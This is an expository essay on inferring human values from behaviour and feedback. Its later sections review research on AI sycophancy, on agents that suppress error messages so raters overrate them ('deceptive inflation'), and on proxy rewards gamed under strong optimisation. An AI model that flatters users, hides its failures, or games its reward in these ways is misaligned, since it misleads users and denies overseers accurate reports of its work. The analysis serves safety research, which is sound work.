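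In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) consider a machine that learns from people's comparisons between two sequences of events. It sees only part of each sequence and has to infer the rest, such as what a chatbot's user was trying to do, using a slightly wrong model of the environment. Each new observation leads to another slightly wrong update, so the errors could accumulate.

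They prove that the errors remain under control if

α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1

Here κ_P is the smallest overlap between what can happen next from any two hidden states, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means that the state makes no difference. κ_Φ is the corresponding overlap between what the machine observes in any two states. If the condition holds, the expected error in the machine's beliefs is at most 1/(1 − α) times a limit on the error from a single update, which is proportional to the error in the model. With κ_P = 0.8 and κ_Φ = 0.5, α is 0.5, so the expected error is at most twice the single-update limit. With both at 0.5, α is 1.25 and there is no guarantee.

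The condition requires an environment whose past quickly stops affecting its future, but people's goals often last for years. Someone studying medicine today will almost certainly be studying it tomorrow, and the same is true of someone studying law. Their possible next states hardly overlap, so κ_P is close to 0 and the condition fails. The condition suits temporary states better, such as what a user wants from their current message.

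When the condition does hold, the error in the inferred reward has two parts. One shrinks as people make more comparisons, but the other, which comes from the faulty model of the environment, does not. Skalse and Abate's result about transition functions is negative, but Zolnouri and Cayci can prove this more reassuring one partly because they assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

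### Language models with assigned preferences

These methods are all hard to test on people, because nobody has an independent record of people's true reward functions. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) avoided part of this difficulty by giving language models preferences and then trying to infer them. They wrote 24 personas that gave different priority to the model's own payoff, other players' payoffs, equality and the environment. The models then played three games in which these aims conflict, including one about contributing to a public good and one about sharing a limited resource.

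A player may cooperate because it cares about the others, because it expects them to cooperate in return, or because it has misjudged them. The researchers therefore fitted the players' preferences together with several kinds of imperfect choice. In their model, a player can discount later rewards, plan only one step ahead, choose inconsistently between good options, repeat its previous action out of habit, and sometimes act without regard to value.

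Models that allowed for these imperfections predicted held-out choices better than more restricted models did, including one that assumed optimal planning. A model fitted to one game also helped predict choices in the others. By contrast, preferences estimated from 15 standard economic tests did not consistently predict what the same language models did in the games.

The inferred preferences broadly matched the personas, although the match varied between games, language models and types of preference. When the two differ, it is unclear whether the inference is wrong or the persona misdescribes how the model behaves. A language model told to care about the environment may not really act on that instruction, in which case inferring a weaker concern could be correct.

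The joint fit also doesn't resolve the ambiguity between preferences and planning. Abels and colleagues chose a short list of imperfections and a particular form for the reward function, and these choices serve as normative assumptions. If a player had some other weakness, such as misreading the rules when the stakes are high, it would appear in the fit as a preference or as one of the listed imperfections.

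## What limited records of behaviour leave out

Abels and colleagues could record every move that their language models made, but records of real people have gaps. Sometimes the learner has too little data. If someone drinks tea on 70% of mornings, an estimate from 100 mornings has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, and four times as many mornings would halve it. In other cases the data are of the wrong kind, and collecting more would only give a more precise estimate of something irrelevant.

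### Snapshots of many people

Most online services record a little about a great many people. Statisticians call such records panel data if they follow the same people over time, and repeated cross-section data if each round of observation covers different people. Steinhardt and Evans point out that it is hard to learn about individuals from repeated cross-section data.

They give the example of an election poll in which a candidate's support rises by two points after a speech. Perhaps 2% of voters switched to the candidate and none switched away, or 6% switched to the candidate and 4% switched away. If support rose from 48% to 50% in a two-way race, the share who switched to the candidate could be anything from 2% to 50%. Polling a million people each time would measure the rise almost exactly but would not narrow that range.

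Value learning has the same problem. Suppose 30% of a language app's users practise on any given day. This could mean that 30% of them practise daily and the rest have given up, or that everybody practises at random on three days in ten. One-day snapshots can't distinguish the two cases, however many the app collects. But if the app follows the same people for a week, 30% of them will practise on all seven days in the first case and about 0.02% in the second, so records of twenty people would probably be enough to tell which is true. A learner that fits one reward function to the snapshots will infer that every user is mildly reluctant to practise, which is wrong about everybody in the first case.

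Long-term plans make the snapshots harder to interpret. On a given evening, one student is revising for an exam and another is at a party. They may want different things, or the second may have sat the same exam that morning. Details such as age and occupation help, because they show how each group changes over time, but Steinhardt and Evans are unsure whether these details help enough.

### Long records with the ending missing

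Companies such as Google and Facebook have long records of individuals, but mainly of what they do online. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who reads course notes and Wikipedia most days for a class. The record will probably include the reading, but it is less likely to include the final exam or the internship the person got by doing well in the class. E-mails might reveal some of this, but the studying will still be better documented than its purpose.

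An incomplete record makes an earlier problem much worse. With all 100 days on record, the odds favoured the theory that a person enjoys dull tasks over a slightly inaccurate theory about their goal by only 1.8 to 1. Without day 100, those odds rise to about 169 to 1.

Some people hardly use computers, and a preference for one kind of physical activity over another may leave little trace online. Conversations with chatbots fill some of these gaps, because people often explain why they are asking, but these conversations still include only what people choose to type.

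### Features that always occur together

A complete record can also be the wrong kind of data if two features always occur together in it. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right. A program trained on it can fail to distinguish getting the coin from running to the right. Even one level with the coin on the left would help the program separate the two, whereas more levels of the same kind would not.

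*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) tested how much harm this does when a machine learns a reward function from people's comparisons. On three benchmark tasks, the learned reward functions predicted new comparisons accurately, but programs that optimised them behaved badly, even when the researchers supplied large amounts of data. The accuracy scores did not reveal the problem, presumably because the test comparisons contained the same coincidences as the training data. The egg learner, which interpreted concern for hens as a liking for high prices, passed its checks for that reason.

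### Values that no choice reveals

There are also things people care about but can't affect. *The Pointers Problem* gives the example of the happiness of people one will never meet. Suppose a person's utility includes a term w × h, where h is a distant stranger's happiness and w is how much the person cares about it. The person chooses between actions a and b by comparing their expected utilities. If neither action changes h, then

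w × E[h | a] − w × E[h | b] = 0

and w has no effect on the choice. It could be 5, 0 or −5. Even a complete record of everything this person would ever do leaves open whether they wish the stranger well. This does no harm until they get an assistant that can affect the stranger.

Economists met the same problem in court cases about pollution. Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993), in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, advised the US government on how to price the damage from oil spills. Fishermen's losses are roughly the missing catch times its market price, and a motel owner can estimate losses by comparing the season with a normal one. But people who never intend to visit a beach may still value its existence, and the panel found "neither obvious nor even subtle behavioral trails" of that value.

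The usual alternative is to ask people in a survey what they would pay to prevent the damage, but their answers can depend little on how much damage would be prevented. In one study, people said they would pay as much on average to save 2,000 migratory birds from dying in oil-filled ponds as to save 20,000 or 200,000. The wording may partly explain this, since the survey described 2,000 birds as much less than 1% of the population and 200,000 as about 2%, which may both have sounded small. In another study, people offered only slightly more to clean up all the lakes in Ontario than to clean up those in one region.

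People are also more likely to promise money than to give it. When researchers asked about protecting the flow of two Montana rivers where rare fish spawn, more people said they would contribute than did when asked for the money. Those who did contribute gave about as much as the others had promised. Arrow and colleagues responded with guidelines for better surveys, but they saw no way to check answers about how much people value things like the existence of a beach, because there is nothing outside the survey to compare them with. They therefore wanted the answers at least to be consistent with one another. This requirement is a normative assumption, and a value learner needs assumptions of the same kind.

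People's choices show some of what they feel about strangers. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) reports that a model with enough parameters can recover people's social preferences from their choices in fine detail and reliably estimate its own uncertainty. This is possible when a choice changes what somebody else gets. Someone who gives to a famine appeal probably also cares about hungry people whom no appeal will mention, but a learner can conclude this only if it has some way to infer unobserved values from observed ones.

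### Inferring values from other values

de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the **value generalization problem**. Let V be a function that gives the value a person would place on any outcome they care about, and let S be the part of it that they have been able to communicate. A machine's estimate may agree with V everywhere in S and still be wrong about everything else. Most people have never had occasion to show that they don't want a scorpion in their bedroom. The problem gets worse as machines become more capable. A program that picks songs needs to know only its user's taste in music, whereas a machine that could cause or prevent a new kind of disaster needs to know what people would think of it.

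The proposed solution is that values have a structure. People value many outcomes because of what they expect them to lead to, so a machine can work out the value of an outcome o from the values of its consequences:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Here r(o) is the value of the outcome for its own sake, and each xᵢ is a possible consequence. If x either happens or doesn't, its impact is

Impact(o, x) = (V(x) − V(not x)) × (P(x | o) − P(x | not o))

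where the probabilities are the person's own. Suppose Miriam gives flu a value of −10 and avoiding it 0. She thinks that a vaccination would cut her risk of flu from 10% to 4%, so it is worth 10 × 0.06 = 0.6 to her. If the needle itself is worth −0.2, the total is 0.4 and she gets the vaccination. A machine that knows this can value things she has never chosen between. If she believes that an air filter in her office would cut the risk from 10% to 7%, it is worth 0.3 to her.

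De Font-Reaulx argues that inverse reinforcement learning misses this structure and would lead to the conclusion that Miriam finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. This criticism is only partly fair, because the standard set-up already separates the reward of an action from Q, which includes the consequences. A learner with a variable for flu and the right risk figures can attribute Miriam's visit to her dislike of flu, although the visit alone would not rule out a fondness for vaccinations. A learner whose model leaves out everything after the visit can't represent the better explanation, that she wants to avoid flu.

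The proposal depends on several premises:

- Much of what people value is instrumental to more basic values.
- A machine can learn those basic values, and what the person believes about causes, from a limited record.
- Statistics about what other people value would not be enough.

The evidence for the instrumental premise is strongest for harms. A scorpion in the bedroom threatens health and sleep, and a catastrophe threatens nearly everything a person cares about, so a machine could predict the person's opinion of either without a precedent. This is useful because mistakes in those cases would do serious harm. Pleasures and attachments are harder to predict. De Font-Reaulx's own list of human values includes Liverpool scoring a goal, the survival of the tiger and a proof of Fermat's last theorem. Someone may value these largely for their own sake, and if r(o) is large, knowing the other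 terms in the sum doesn't help much. De Font-Reaulx also cites a large body of neuroscience suggesting that the brain calculates expected values. That supports the formula, but it doesn't show that there are few basic values.

A further argument is that people predict one another's values all the time. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident that this person wants no scorpion in the bedroom tonight. That confidence is justified, but the fact that hardly anybody wants one would justify it equally well. Testing the theory would require someone with unusual basic values, perhaps a zoologist who keeps scorpions, whose opinions an observer could work out but could not get from a survey.

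De Font-Reaulx accepts that population statistics work for music, where Spotify can predict whether a listener will like a band they have never heard, but argues that such statistics should fail for very personal situations and for events without precedent. This is true of methods that look up similar people or similar events. Language models, however, learn from statistical patterns in text, and they can explain why people would object to a disaster that has never happened. They seem to have picked up much of the structure that de Font-Reaulx describes. This supports the conclusion that unseen values are predictable, but weakens the premise that statistics can't predict them.

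The premise about beliefs is the weakest. If Ben takes a tin of anchovies from a shelf, he may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. Knowing that he hates anchovies would show that he made a mistake, but a machine won't always have such a clue. When it does discover a false belief, it still has to decide how to respond. Suppose a smoker gives the pleasure of smoking a value of 1 and a serious illness −100. They believe that smoking raises their risk of illness by 0.1 percentage points, so by the formula smoking is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 to them. If it really raises the risk by 10 points, then with the same basic values it is worth 1 − 10 = −9. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether a machine should help this person to smoke.

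### Teaching with a few examples

The formula also doesn't specify how far a basic value extends. Someone who gives to a famine appeal may value the welfare of all people, or only of those whose faces they have seen. A teacher could try to convey the right category by giving examples. In *How to get value learning and reference wrong*, Steiner (2019) revisits his own essay on whether a few examples could teach an AI right from wrong.

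The machine in that essay has three parts. The first learns a model of the world from unlabelled data. The second learns from some labelled examples of good behaviour to classify states of the world as good or not. The third chooses actions that lead to states the classifier scores as strongly good. Steiner expected this to fail because many concepts fit a handful of examples about as well as the one the teacher has in mind.

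Which of these concepts the learner picks depends on what it already knows. Steiner compares teaching an ancient Roman about horses with teaching them about potassium-40, a radioactive form of potassium. Pointing and broken Latin would be enough for horses, even though a computer program that recognises horses may have to be very large. Potassium-40 is physically simpler, but the Roman would need a long course in chemistry first, because describing it using concepts they already have takes much longer than describing a horse.

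Under the simplicity priors discussed earlier, each extra bit in a hypothesis's code halves its initial probability. If a learner's code for "horse" is 12 bits long and its code for "horse or mule" is 20, it initially considers "horse" 256 times more likely. A learner with the lengths reversed favours "horse or mule" by the same factor. If both learners then see the same three horses, and the two concepts explain those examples equally well, each learner's odds stay the same. Teaching with a few examples therefore works well only if the learner has short codes for the concepts people find obvious. Language models come much closer to this than anything available when Steiner wrote, because they learn from text in which people use those concepts.

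Even with a good prior, a machine given enough examples can still favour the hypothesis that predicts them best, which is "whatever people would give as an example". That category includes a plastic strawberry realistic enough to fool the teacher. Steiner hoped to avoid this by having the machine treat the teacher as a partner who knows the right answer and is trying to point to it. But the machine then has to identify which part of the world is the teacher, and explaining that to it is another case of the same problem. Steiner concluded that a machine must understand people quite deeply before it can learn from their examples.

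The examples may also fail to cover what the machine can do. In the discussion under *Communicating concepts in value learning*, a commenter imagined showing an excellent engineering AI millions of good burritos, along with millions of bad burritos and other objects, and asking it to make something more like the good ones. The result could resemble a good burrito except that it contained a tiny self-replicating robot or a new poison. None of the bad examples would rule this out, because people can't make such things. Someone replied that the machine would be more trustworthy if it had also seen what happens when people eat burritos, which more examples of burritos alone would not show.

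The essay suggests keeping the examples and reinterpreting them whenever the machine's understanding of the world improves. A Roman who later studied chemistry could then at least go back to the teacher's samples and see what they had in common.

### Which data would help

The table matches each fault to the data that would correct it.

| Fault | Example | Data that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Someone chooses tea or coffee partly at random | More of the same |
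| Snapshots of different people | 30% of an app's users practise each day | Longer records of the same people |
| Confounded features | The coin is always on the right | Varied or experimental conditions that separate the features |
| A value that no choice affects | The happiness of a distant stranger | Questions, or choices that affect similar people |
| Misspecification | A straight line fitted to a curve | New conditions can expose it, but only a wider model space cures it |
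| Unknown rationality | A smoker who may be addicted or may simply like smoking | No behavioural data |

The last row follows from Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that even a person's complete behaviour is compatible with any reward function.

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, show why data alone can't cure misspecification. Let f* be the true function, f̄ the best approximation to it in the model space, and f̂ the one the learner ends up with. The average squared error is

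E[(f̄ − f*)²] + E[(f̂ − f̄)²] + 2 E[(f̄ − f*)(f̂ − f̄)]

The training data affect only f̂, so they can't change the first term. For the parabola y = x², the best straight line between 0 and 2 has an average squared error of 0.089. A learner that has seen only the range from 0 to 1 fits a different line, with an error of 0.67 over the whole range. Data from the rest of the range would remove 0.58 of that, and the last 0.089 would remain until somebody allowed the learner to draw curves. (The third term is zero here. In more complicated models it can make the error larger or smaller.)

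### Choosing what to ask

A machine that can ask questions doesn't have to wait for the right data to turn up. In **active learning**, it chooses the question whose answer it expects to reduce its uncertainty most. If w stands for the person's values and q for the answer, the expected reduction is

I(w; q) = H(w) − E[H(w | q)]

where H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits.

Suppose a food delivery assistant knows only that somebody orders lentil soup every week, and considers it equally likely that they want something cheap, quick, healthy or vegetarian. That is 2 bits of uncertainty. If the assistant offers a choice between the soup and an expensive, slow, unhealthy beef burger, all four hypotheses predict the same answer, so it learns nothing. A choice between a cheap, quick sausage roll and an expensive, slow vegetable stew is more informative. Two hypotheses predict each answer,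 so a reliable answer gives 1 bit. If the person picks the stew, a choice between grilled fish and deep-fried cauliflower will show whether they want healthy or vegetarian food. If people give the wrong answer 10% of the time, each of these two questions provides about half as much information.

In October 2026, Merker and colleagues used this formula in their robot that asks people to choose between two movements. A standard learner starts with conclusions drawn from the demonstrations about every feature, including those the person neglected, and has to use its early questions to correct its mistakes about the neglected ones. Their robot discards its conclusions about the neglected features before it asks anything, and assumes that features a language model labels irrelevant have weights near zero. Nearly all its uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so the formula selects questions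 about them.

The researchers tested this in two simulated scenes. A robot arm carried a utensil past a stove in one and a cup of coffee past a laptop in the other. Each scene had four relevant features and four irrelevant objects. The robot started with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of the relevant features, and the researchers tried every single feature and every pair, which made 20 cases across the two scenes. On average, the robot did 13.0% better than the standard method after five questions and 11.3% better after ten. The largest gain came after four questions in the stove scene. The robot gained less when it discounted only the irrelevant objects, so much of the benefit seems to come from discarding misleading evidence.

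Twelve people then answered questions about the coffee scene. Starting from the corrected beliefs significantly improved what the robot learned. So did telling people which feature the robot was unsure about, and doing both helped more than the sum of their separate effects. People found the questions easier when they were told the feature, but they didn't feel better able to express what the robot needed to learn. In the simulations, directing attention to one neglected feature helped at first and then made the results worse, because the answers never showed how to balance that feature against the others.

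The study with people was a favourable test because the researchers told the participants what to want and told the robot which features the demonstrations had left out. In practice, the robot would have to identify those features itself, and if it got them wrong, it would discard good evidence.

### Questions in the wrong variables

These questions vary only the features on the robot's list. If the person orders lentil soup because a friend runs the kitchen that makes it, none of the assistant's four hypotheses is true. The person still has to choose between the sausage roll and the stew, and then between the fish and the cauliflower, so they follow some minor preference. The assistant becomes fairly sure they are a vegetarian. It will never ask about the kitchen, because the answer would not help it choose between its hypotheses. The machine that asked people to rank pictures of worlds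 missed the unreported killing for the same reason.

Tang and colleagues point out that active learning uses the model twice, to choose the data and then to interpret them, so a wrong model does damage at both steps. On the parabola, a learner with a linear model will take half its measurements at x = 0 and half at x = 2, because the two ends are the most informative places to measure a straight line. It fits y = 2x, which has an average squared error of 0.53 over the range. That is six times the error of the best line, which it would have found by measuring evenly. The fitted line also passes exactly through both points, so the data contain no evidence of a curve.

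They propose choosing data that are informative, resemble the situations in which the machine will be used, and tend to push the machine's errors in the opposite direction to those caused by the model. This limits the damage from a missing variable, although the model still lacks that variable. In their experiments, it worked better than choosing data only for how informative they were.

People can supply a missing feature if the machine lets them answer in their own words. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a robot that changes its list of features when somebody corrects it. If a person says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model adds distance from the laptop as a feature and writes code to measure it. The model then broadens the feature to cover all electronic devices and removes an irrelevant feature about a bowl.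 The correction therefore widens the model space and changes the level of description.

In seven simulated navigation tasks, this robot scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is the best possible behaviour. A robot that could only add features scored as low as 0.59, and one that had a language model rewrite the whole list in a single step scored as low as 0.64. Twelve people who corrected simulated robots rated this one significantly better than two alternatives at understanding what they meant.

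The person's instruction should be used to edit the reward model's list of features. *Masked IRL* (2025) found that giving the model the instruction only as an extra input was not enough, because the model could still rely on accidental correlations in the demonstrations.

In the study with corrections, participants taught the robot preferences that the researchers had assigned, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. Most people share these preferences, so a language model can easily infer the reason behind a correction. The researchers acknowledge that the method fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. Suppose someone asks the robot to keep coffee away from a wooden bowl because their mother carved it. The language model might infer that the concern is stains on wood, and the robot would then avoid the wooden table too.

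## Whether the errors become dangerous in advanced AI

A robot that needlessly avoids a wooden table is a nuisance. Many researchers worry that the same kind of mistake could do very serious harm in a much more capable system. Their argument needs four premises:

1. The system's picture of human values leaves out something that matters.
2. The data it learns from will not reveal the omission.
3. It optimises hard enough for the omission to do serious harm.
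4. People cannot correct it in time.

All four conditions have to be true of the same system, so a designer who can reliably make one of them false has answered the argument. They are not independent, though, because a system that learns to hide its failures makes an omission harder to find and to correct.

### Do language models already know what people want?

One objection is that modern AI has already refuted the claim about omissions. Early discussions of AI risk often featured a machine that takes instructions too literally, such as one that drives at 200 kilometres an hour when told to get a passenger to the airport as fast as possible. A current language model given the same instruction suggests a taxi and allows time for traffic, because it has learned from human text what people usually mean by such requests. Developers could even avoid inferring values from behaviour by using a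 language model as the reward function, describing an outcome to it and asking how good that outcome is.

This is a strong objection to worries about crude omissions. An assistant built on a language model would be very unlikely to confuse concern for hens with a love of high prices. But a system can have a concept without the concept directing what it does. A salesman on commission may understand that a customer doesn't need an extended warranty, and use that understanding to sell them one. Language models learn most of their concepts by predicting text. Later training affects which of those concepts guide their behaviour and can favour the wrong ones.

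Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear even when it is wrong, is a familiar example. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, asked three openly documented language models questions about mathematics and medicine, then pushed back with increasingly forceful objections. The finished models switched from a right answer to a wrong one at rates of 43% to 68%. Lack of knowledge can't fully explain these switches, since the models had just answered correctly.

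Using a language model as the reward function has a related weakness. A model that scores nearly every ordinary outcome correctly may still score a few strange ones too high, and a system that searches for the highest score will tend to find those.

### One score for many raters

Today, omissions are easiest to find in the reward model, which gives each answer a single score. Raters differ, but the usual reward model has no variable for who is rating.

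Suppose someone asks what a cancer test involves, and the language model can give a plain answer or a jokey one. For 60% of raters the jokey answer is better by 2, and for the other 40% it is worse by 10. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the first group picks the jokey answer 88% of the time and the second almost never, so it wins 53% of the comparisons. The reward model therefore scores it 0.11 higher than the plain answer. But if different people's scores can be added together, the jokey answer is worse by 2.8 on average. The reward model's score doesn't reflect this because a rater who hates an answer can only vote against it.

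With three or more answers, a single score per answer may not even reproduce how often raters choose each one. Suppose half the raters value A 2 units more than B and B 2 units more than C, while the other half have no preference. A beats B 69% of the time, and B beats C equally often. Under the formula, A should then beat C 83% of the time, but it does so only 74% of the time.

The drinks shop had the same problem when its records left out the temperature, and the natural remedy is again to add the missing variable. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, studied the effect of giving a language model more information about its user. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to invite agreement and gave them to 14 models. Putting a profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate at which the models endorsed claims that needed correction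 by an average of 7.0 percentage points. A profile may help a system respect differences between people, but it also gives the system information about what each person would like to hear.

### Where sycophancy comes from

Researchers have often blamed sycophancy on the raters. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on preferences would make it worse. They consider training that raises the reward model's score but penalises the language model for moving far from its starting point. In the ideal case, the result is

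new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(k × score)

where k measures how hard the training pushes. Suppose a user states a false belief, and before this training the language model agrees 20% of the time. If agreeing answers score 0.5 more than corrections, agreement rises to 29% at k = 1 and to 65% at k = 4. If corrections score 0.5 more, agreement falls to 3% at k = 4. A model that already knew the facts well and agreed only 1% of the time would rise to just 7%, even with the reward favouring agreement.

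A reward model will favour agreeing with a user's mistake over correcting it if, when raters compare the two answers, their log-odds of choosing the agreeing one are positive on average. This assumes that a single score can fit the raters' choices. Raters might choose the agreeing answer because it seems kinder or because they share the user's mistake. Their bias is towards whatever the user believes, so it can favour either side of a debate.

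To see how common this is, Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The researchers then generated several new answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As they generated more answers per question, the ones they kept became more sycophantic on the questions where agreement had scored higher and less sycophantic on the others.

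They propose subtracting a penalty from the score whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.5 would keep agreement at 20%. They prove that the smallest sufficient penalty changes the trained model as little as possible, but they did not test the method. It also requires a reliable detector of agreement, which the language model could learn to evade.

Two studies from late 2026 attribute less of the sycophancy to raters. Yang and colleagues ran three tests of sycophancy on three models at each stage of training. Before preference training, developers had trained the models to imitate selected good answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. In all nine comparisons, sycophancy after this stage was at least 92% of its level after preference training. Preference training raised it in four of the nine, by 4.2 points on average. On the test of flattering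 advice, sycophancy had already risen from 47% to 78% during supervised fine-tuning.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three large collections of human preferences. In one of them, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time. The gap was slightly smaller in the second collection and only 1.5 points in the third. The gap was often largest when the user was right and agreement was therefore appropriate. But when users made indefensible moral claims, it was 23.4 points in the collection of votes from an open website and slightly negative in the collection designed to represent diverse values.

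These findings are compatible with the mathematics, which shows when preference training increases sycophancy but not how often this happens. If the scores favour agreement on a third of questions and correction on the rest, the effects may largely cancel out. The three models in Yang's study were also small (3 to 8 billion parameters), so larger ones may behave differently.

The argument about omissions depends little on which stage of training is responsible. In data where most users are right, agreeing with the user and telling the truth usually coincide, as high prices and humane treatment did in the egg shop. A system trained on such data can learn to agree with users while still representing the truth.

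### Raters who see only part of what happened

An omission is less worrying if the feedback will expose it. But the person who rates an AI agent's work on a long task may see only a summary or a log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what a system learns from such a rater if its designers assume the rater saw everything.

In one model, a rater sees only part of what happened, forms beliefs about the whole from that part, and prefers whatever seems better according to those beliefs. With unlimited comparisons from this rater, the system learns how good each course of action looks to the rater and then optimises that.

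One of their examples is an agent that installs software. The agent can suppress error messages, so that a failed installation leaves nothing in the log. With invented numbers, suppose a successful installation is worth 6 to the user, a failed one −4, and a failed one with suppressed errors −5, because it is harder to repair. Not trying is worth 0, and half of all attempts succeed. A user who finds nothing in the log has to guess whether the agent hid a failure or never tried.

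| What the agent does | True average value | How it looks if the user gives hiding a 10% probability | How it looks if the user gives hiding a 90% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't try | 0 | −0.5 | −4.5 |
| Tries and shows errors | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tries and hides errors | 0.5 | 2.75 | 0.75 |

A system trained on this user's ratings learns to hide errors unless the user, on seeing an empty log, thinks there is at least an 80% chance that the system is hiding errors. Few people are that suspicious of software they use every day.

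Lang and colleagues call this **deceptive inflation**, in which the system looks better than the truly best policy would and leads the rater to overestimate it by more. Suspicion can cause the opposite problem, **overjustification**, in which a system sacrifices real value to avoid being underrated. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends the whole hour reporting last week's work when 15 minutes would be enough, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. They prove that the system must show at least one of these faults if the policy that looks best differs from the truly best one and the log depends only on what happened.

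Modelling the user's beliefs correctly helps, but may not be enough. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the user thinks there is a 10% chance that it did, a rating of 6 could mean that the installation is worth 6 in both cases, but it could also mean that it is worth 5 without suppression and 15 with it. No further ratings of such logs can rule out the second possibility, and a system that acted on it would keep suppressing errors. In four small simulations, the standard method never found the best policy, while a method given the user's beliefs found it in three, once by luck.

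The result is more encouraging where no such ambiguity remains, because small errors in the assumed beliefs then cause only small errors in the inferred values. Small errors in the discount factor, which Skalse and Abate studied, can cause large ones.

This supports the claim that routine feedback will not reveal an omission, but developers can also inspect some of the work in full. If an agent hides errors in 5% of its jobs, a complete check of 60 random jobs has a 95% chance of catching it. If a fault occurs once in 100,000 jobs, the same chance of catching it requires about 300,000 checks. Inspectors also have to recognise the fault. Researchers can measure sycophancy because they know which of the users' claims are false, but nobody has a list of correct answers for values that people have never put into words.

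John Wentworth points out in *Alignment By Default* that trial and error has a similar weakness. If developers try many training methods and keep the systems that seem to do what people want, they are selecting for that appearance. He expects this to be the main way the approach fails, even if no system intends to deceive anyone.

### When leaving something out does unlimited harm

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when it is harmful to optimise a goal that leaves something out. In its model, the state of the world consists of L attributes, and a person's utility U increases with each of them. A constraint function C represents limited resources. It also increases with each attribute and must not exceed zero. A robot's proxy goal depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps increasing the proxy until its value is as close as possible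 to the maximum.

They illustrate this with a content recommendation system. The person cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and their utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can total at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two at 7, so utility is 16. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. As the robot shifts resources towards them, utility rises to 20 when all four are at 5. If the robot continues, revenue and engagement reach about 7.1, the other two fall to zero, and utility drops to 14.1.

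The system was useful at first, and the overall loss is small because the constraint limits how bad things can get. The theorem describes when there is no such limit. For any level of utility, however low, optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually push utility below it if two conditions hold:

- The set of possible states with at least a given utility is always compact. Roughly, a big enough change in any direction is either impossible or bad.
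- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

To see why, consider the state that scores highest on the proxy among those with acceptable utility. The robot can always take a little more from the omitted attribute and use it to increase something in the proxy. The new state scores higher on the proxy, so its utility cannot be acceptable, and the robot will move beyond the acceptable states.

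The first condition holds, for example, if utility and the constraint are both sums over separate attributes, each extra unit of an attribute uses at least some minimum amount of resources, and the utility it adds per unit of resources shrinks towards zero.

When a robot's objective omits an attribute, the harm depends heavily on how far that attribute can fall. Suppose a factory's output x and state of repair y can total at most 10, and their combined value is 2 − 2⁻ˣ − 2⁻ʸ. Both start at 5, which gives a value of 1.94. A robot that maximises only output will run down the machinery as long as doing so increases output.

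| Lowest possible state of repair | Final output | Final value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.0 |
| −5 | 15 | −30 |
| −10 | 20 | −1,022 |

When the theorem's conditions don't hold, harm is possible but not certain. In the first row, the factory loses about half its value and then the damage stops. The theorem also assumes that everything competes for resources, but a town that reduces traffic to make its roads safer may also make them quieter, even though noise was not in its goal. The theorem doesn't show how long the harm takes. The recommendation system was entirely beneficial until all four attributes reached 5, so the outcome depends largely on whether someone stops it there.

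The theorem concerns proxies that leave out an attribute, but a proxy that gives something the wrong weight can also fail badly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that a small reward for a step towards a goal can stop a system from ever pursuing the goal. Suppose a holiday is worth 100 and takes 200 weeks to save for. Someone who takes one whenever they can afford it gets 0.5 a week on average. Suppose an assistant's reward function also gives 1 for each week in which the full sum is in the bank. The assistant then gets more reward by never booking the holiday, and the person gets nothing. Value learners are prone to this mistake, as in the example of the theory that a student enjoys dull tasks.

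Strong optimisation can also reverse the effect of a reward that is right on average. Shapira and colleagues show that rare answers with very high scores can dominate as training gets stronger. Suppose every correction scores 1, while agreeing answers score 0 except for one in a hundred that scores 5. Corrections then score 0.95 higher on average. A language model that agrees 20% of the time before training would agree 19% of the time after training at strength k = 1, but 88% of the time at k = 2. A developer who tested only k = 1 would therefore see no sign of the increase.

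Real training usually stops well short of the maximum, partly because developers penalise large changes, so unlimited harm is an unrealistic description of current systems. But more capable systems can search through more options, which brings them closer to the theorem's assumptions.

### Would an uncertain machine let people correct it?

People can still switch off a harmful system if it lets them. One hope is that a machine unsure of what people want will accept correction. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) explains that such a machine would treat an attempt to switch it off as evidence that being off is better.

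Suppose a machine estimates that its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average. If the machine first lets a person decide, and the person always knows whether the plan is good, the average rises to 6, because the person blocks the plan when it is bad. If the person is wrong 1% of the time, the average is still 5.9. The machine therefore has a reason to defer even if nobody programmed it to obey.

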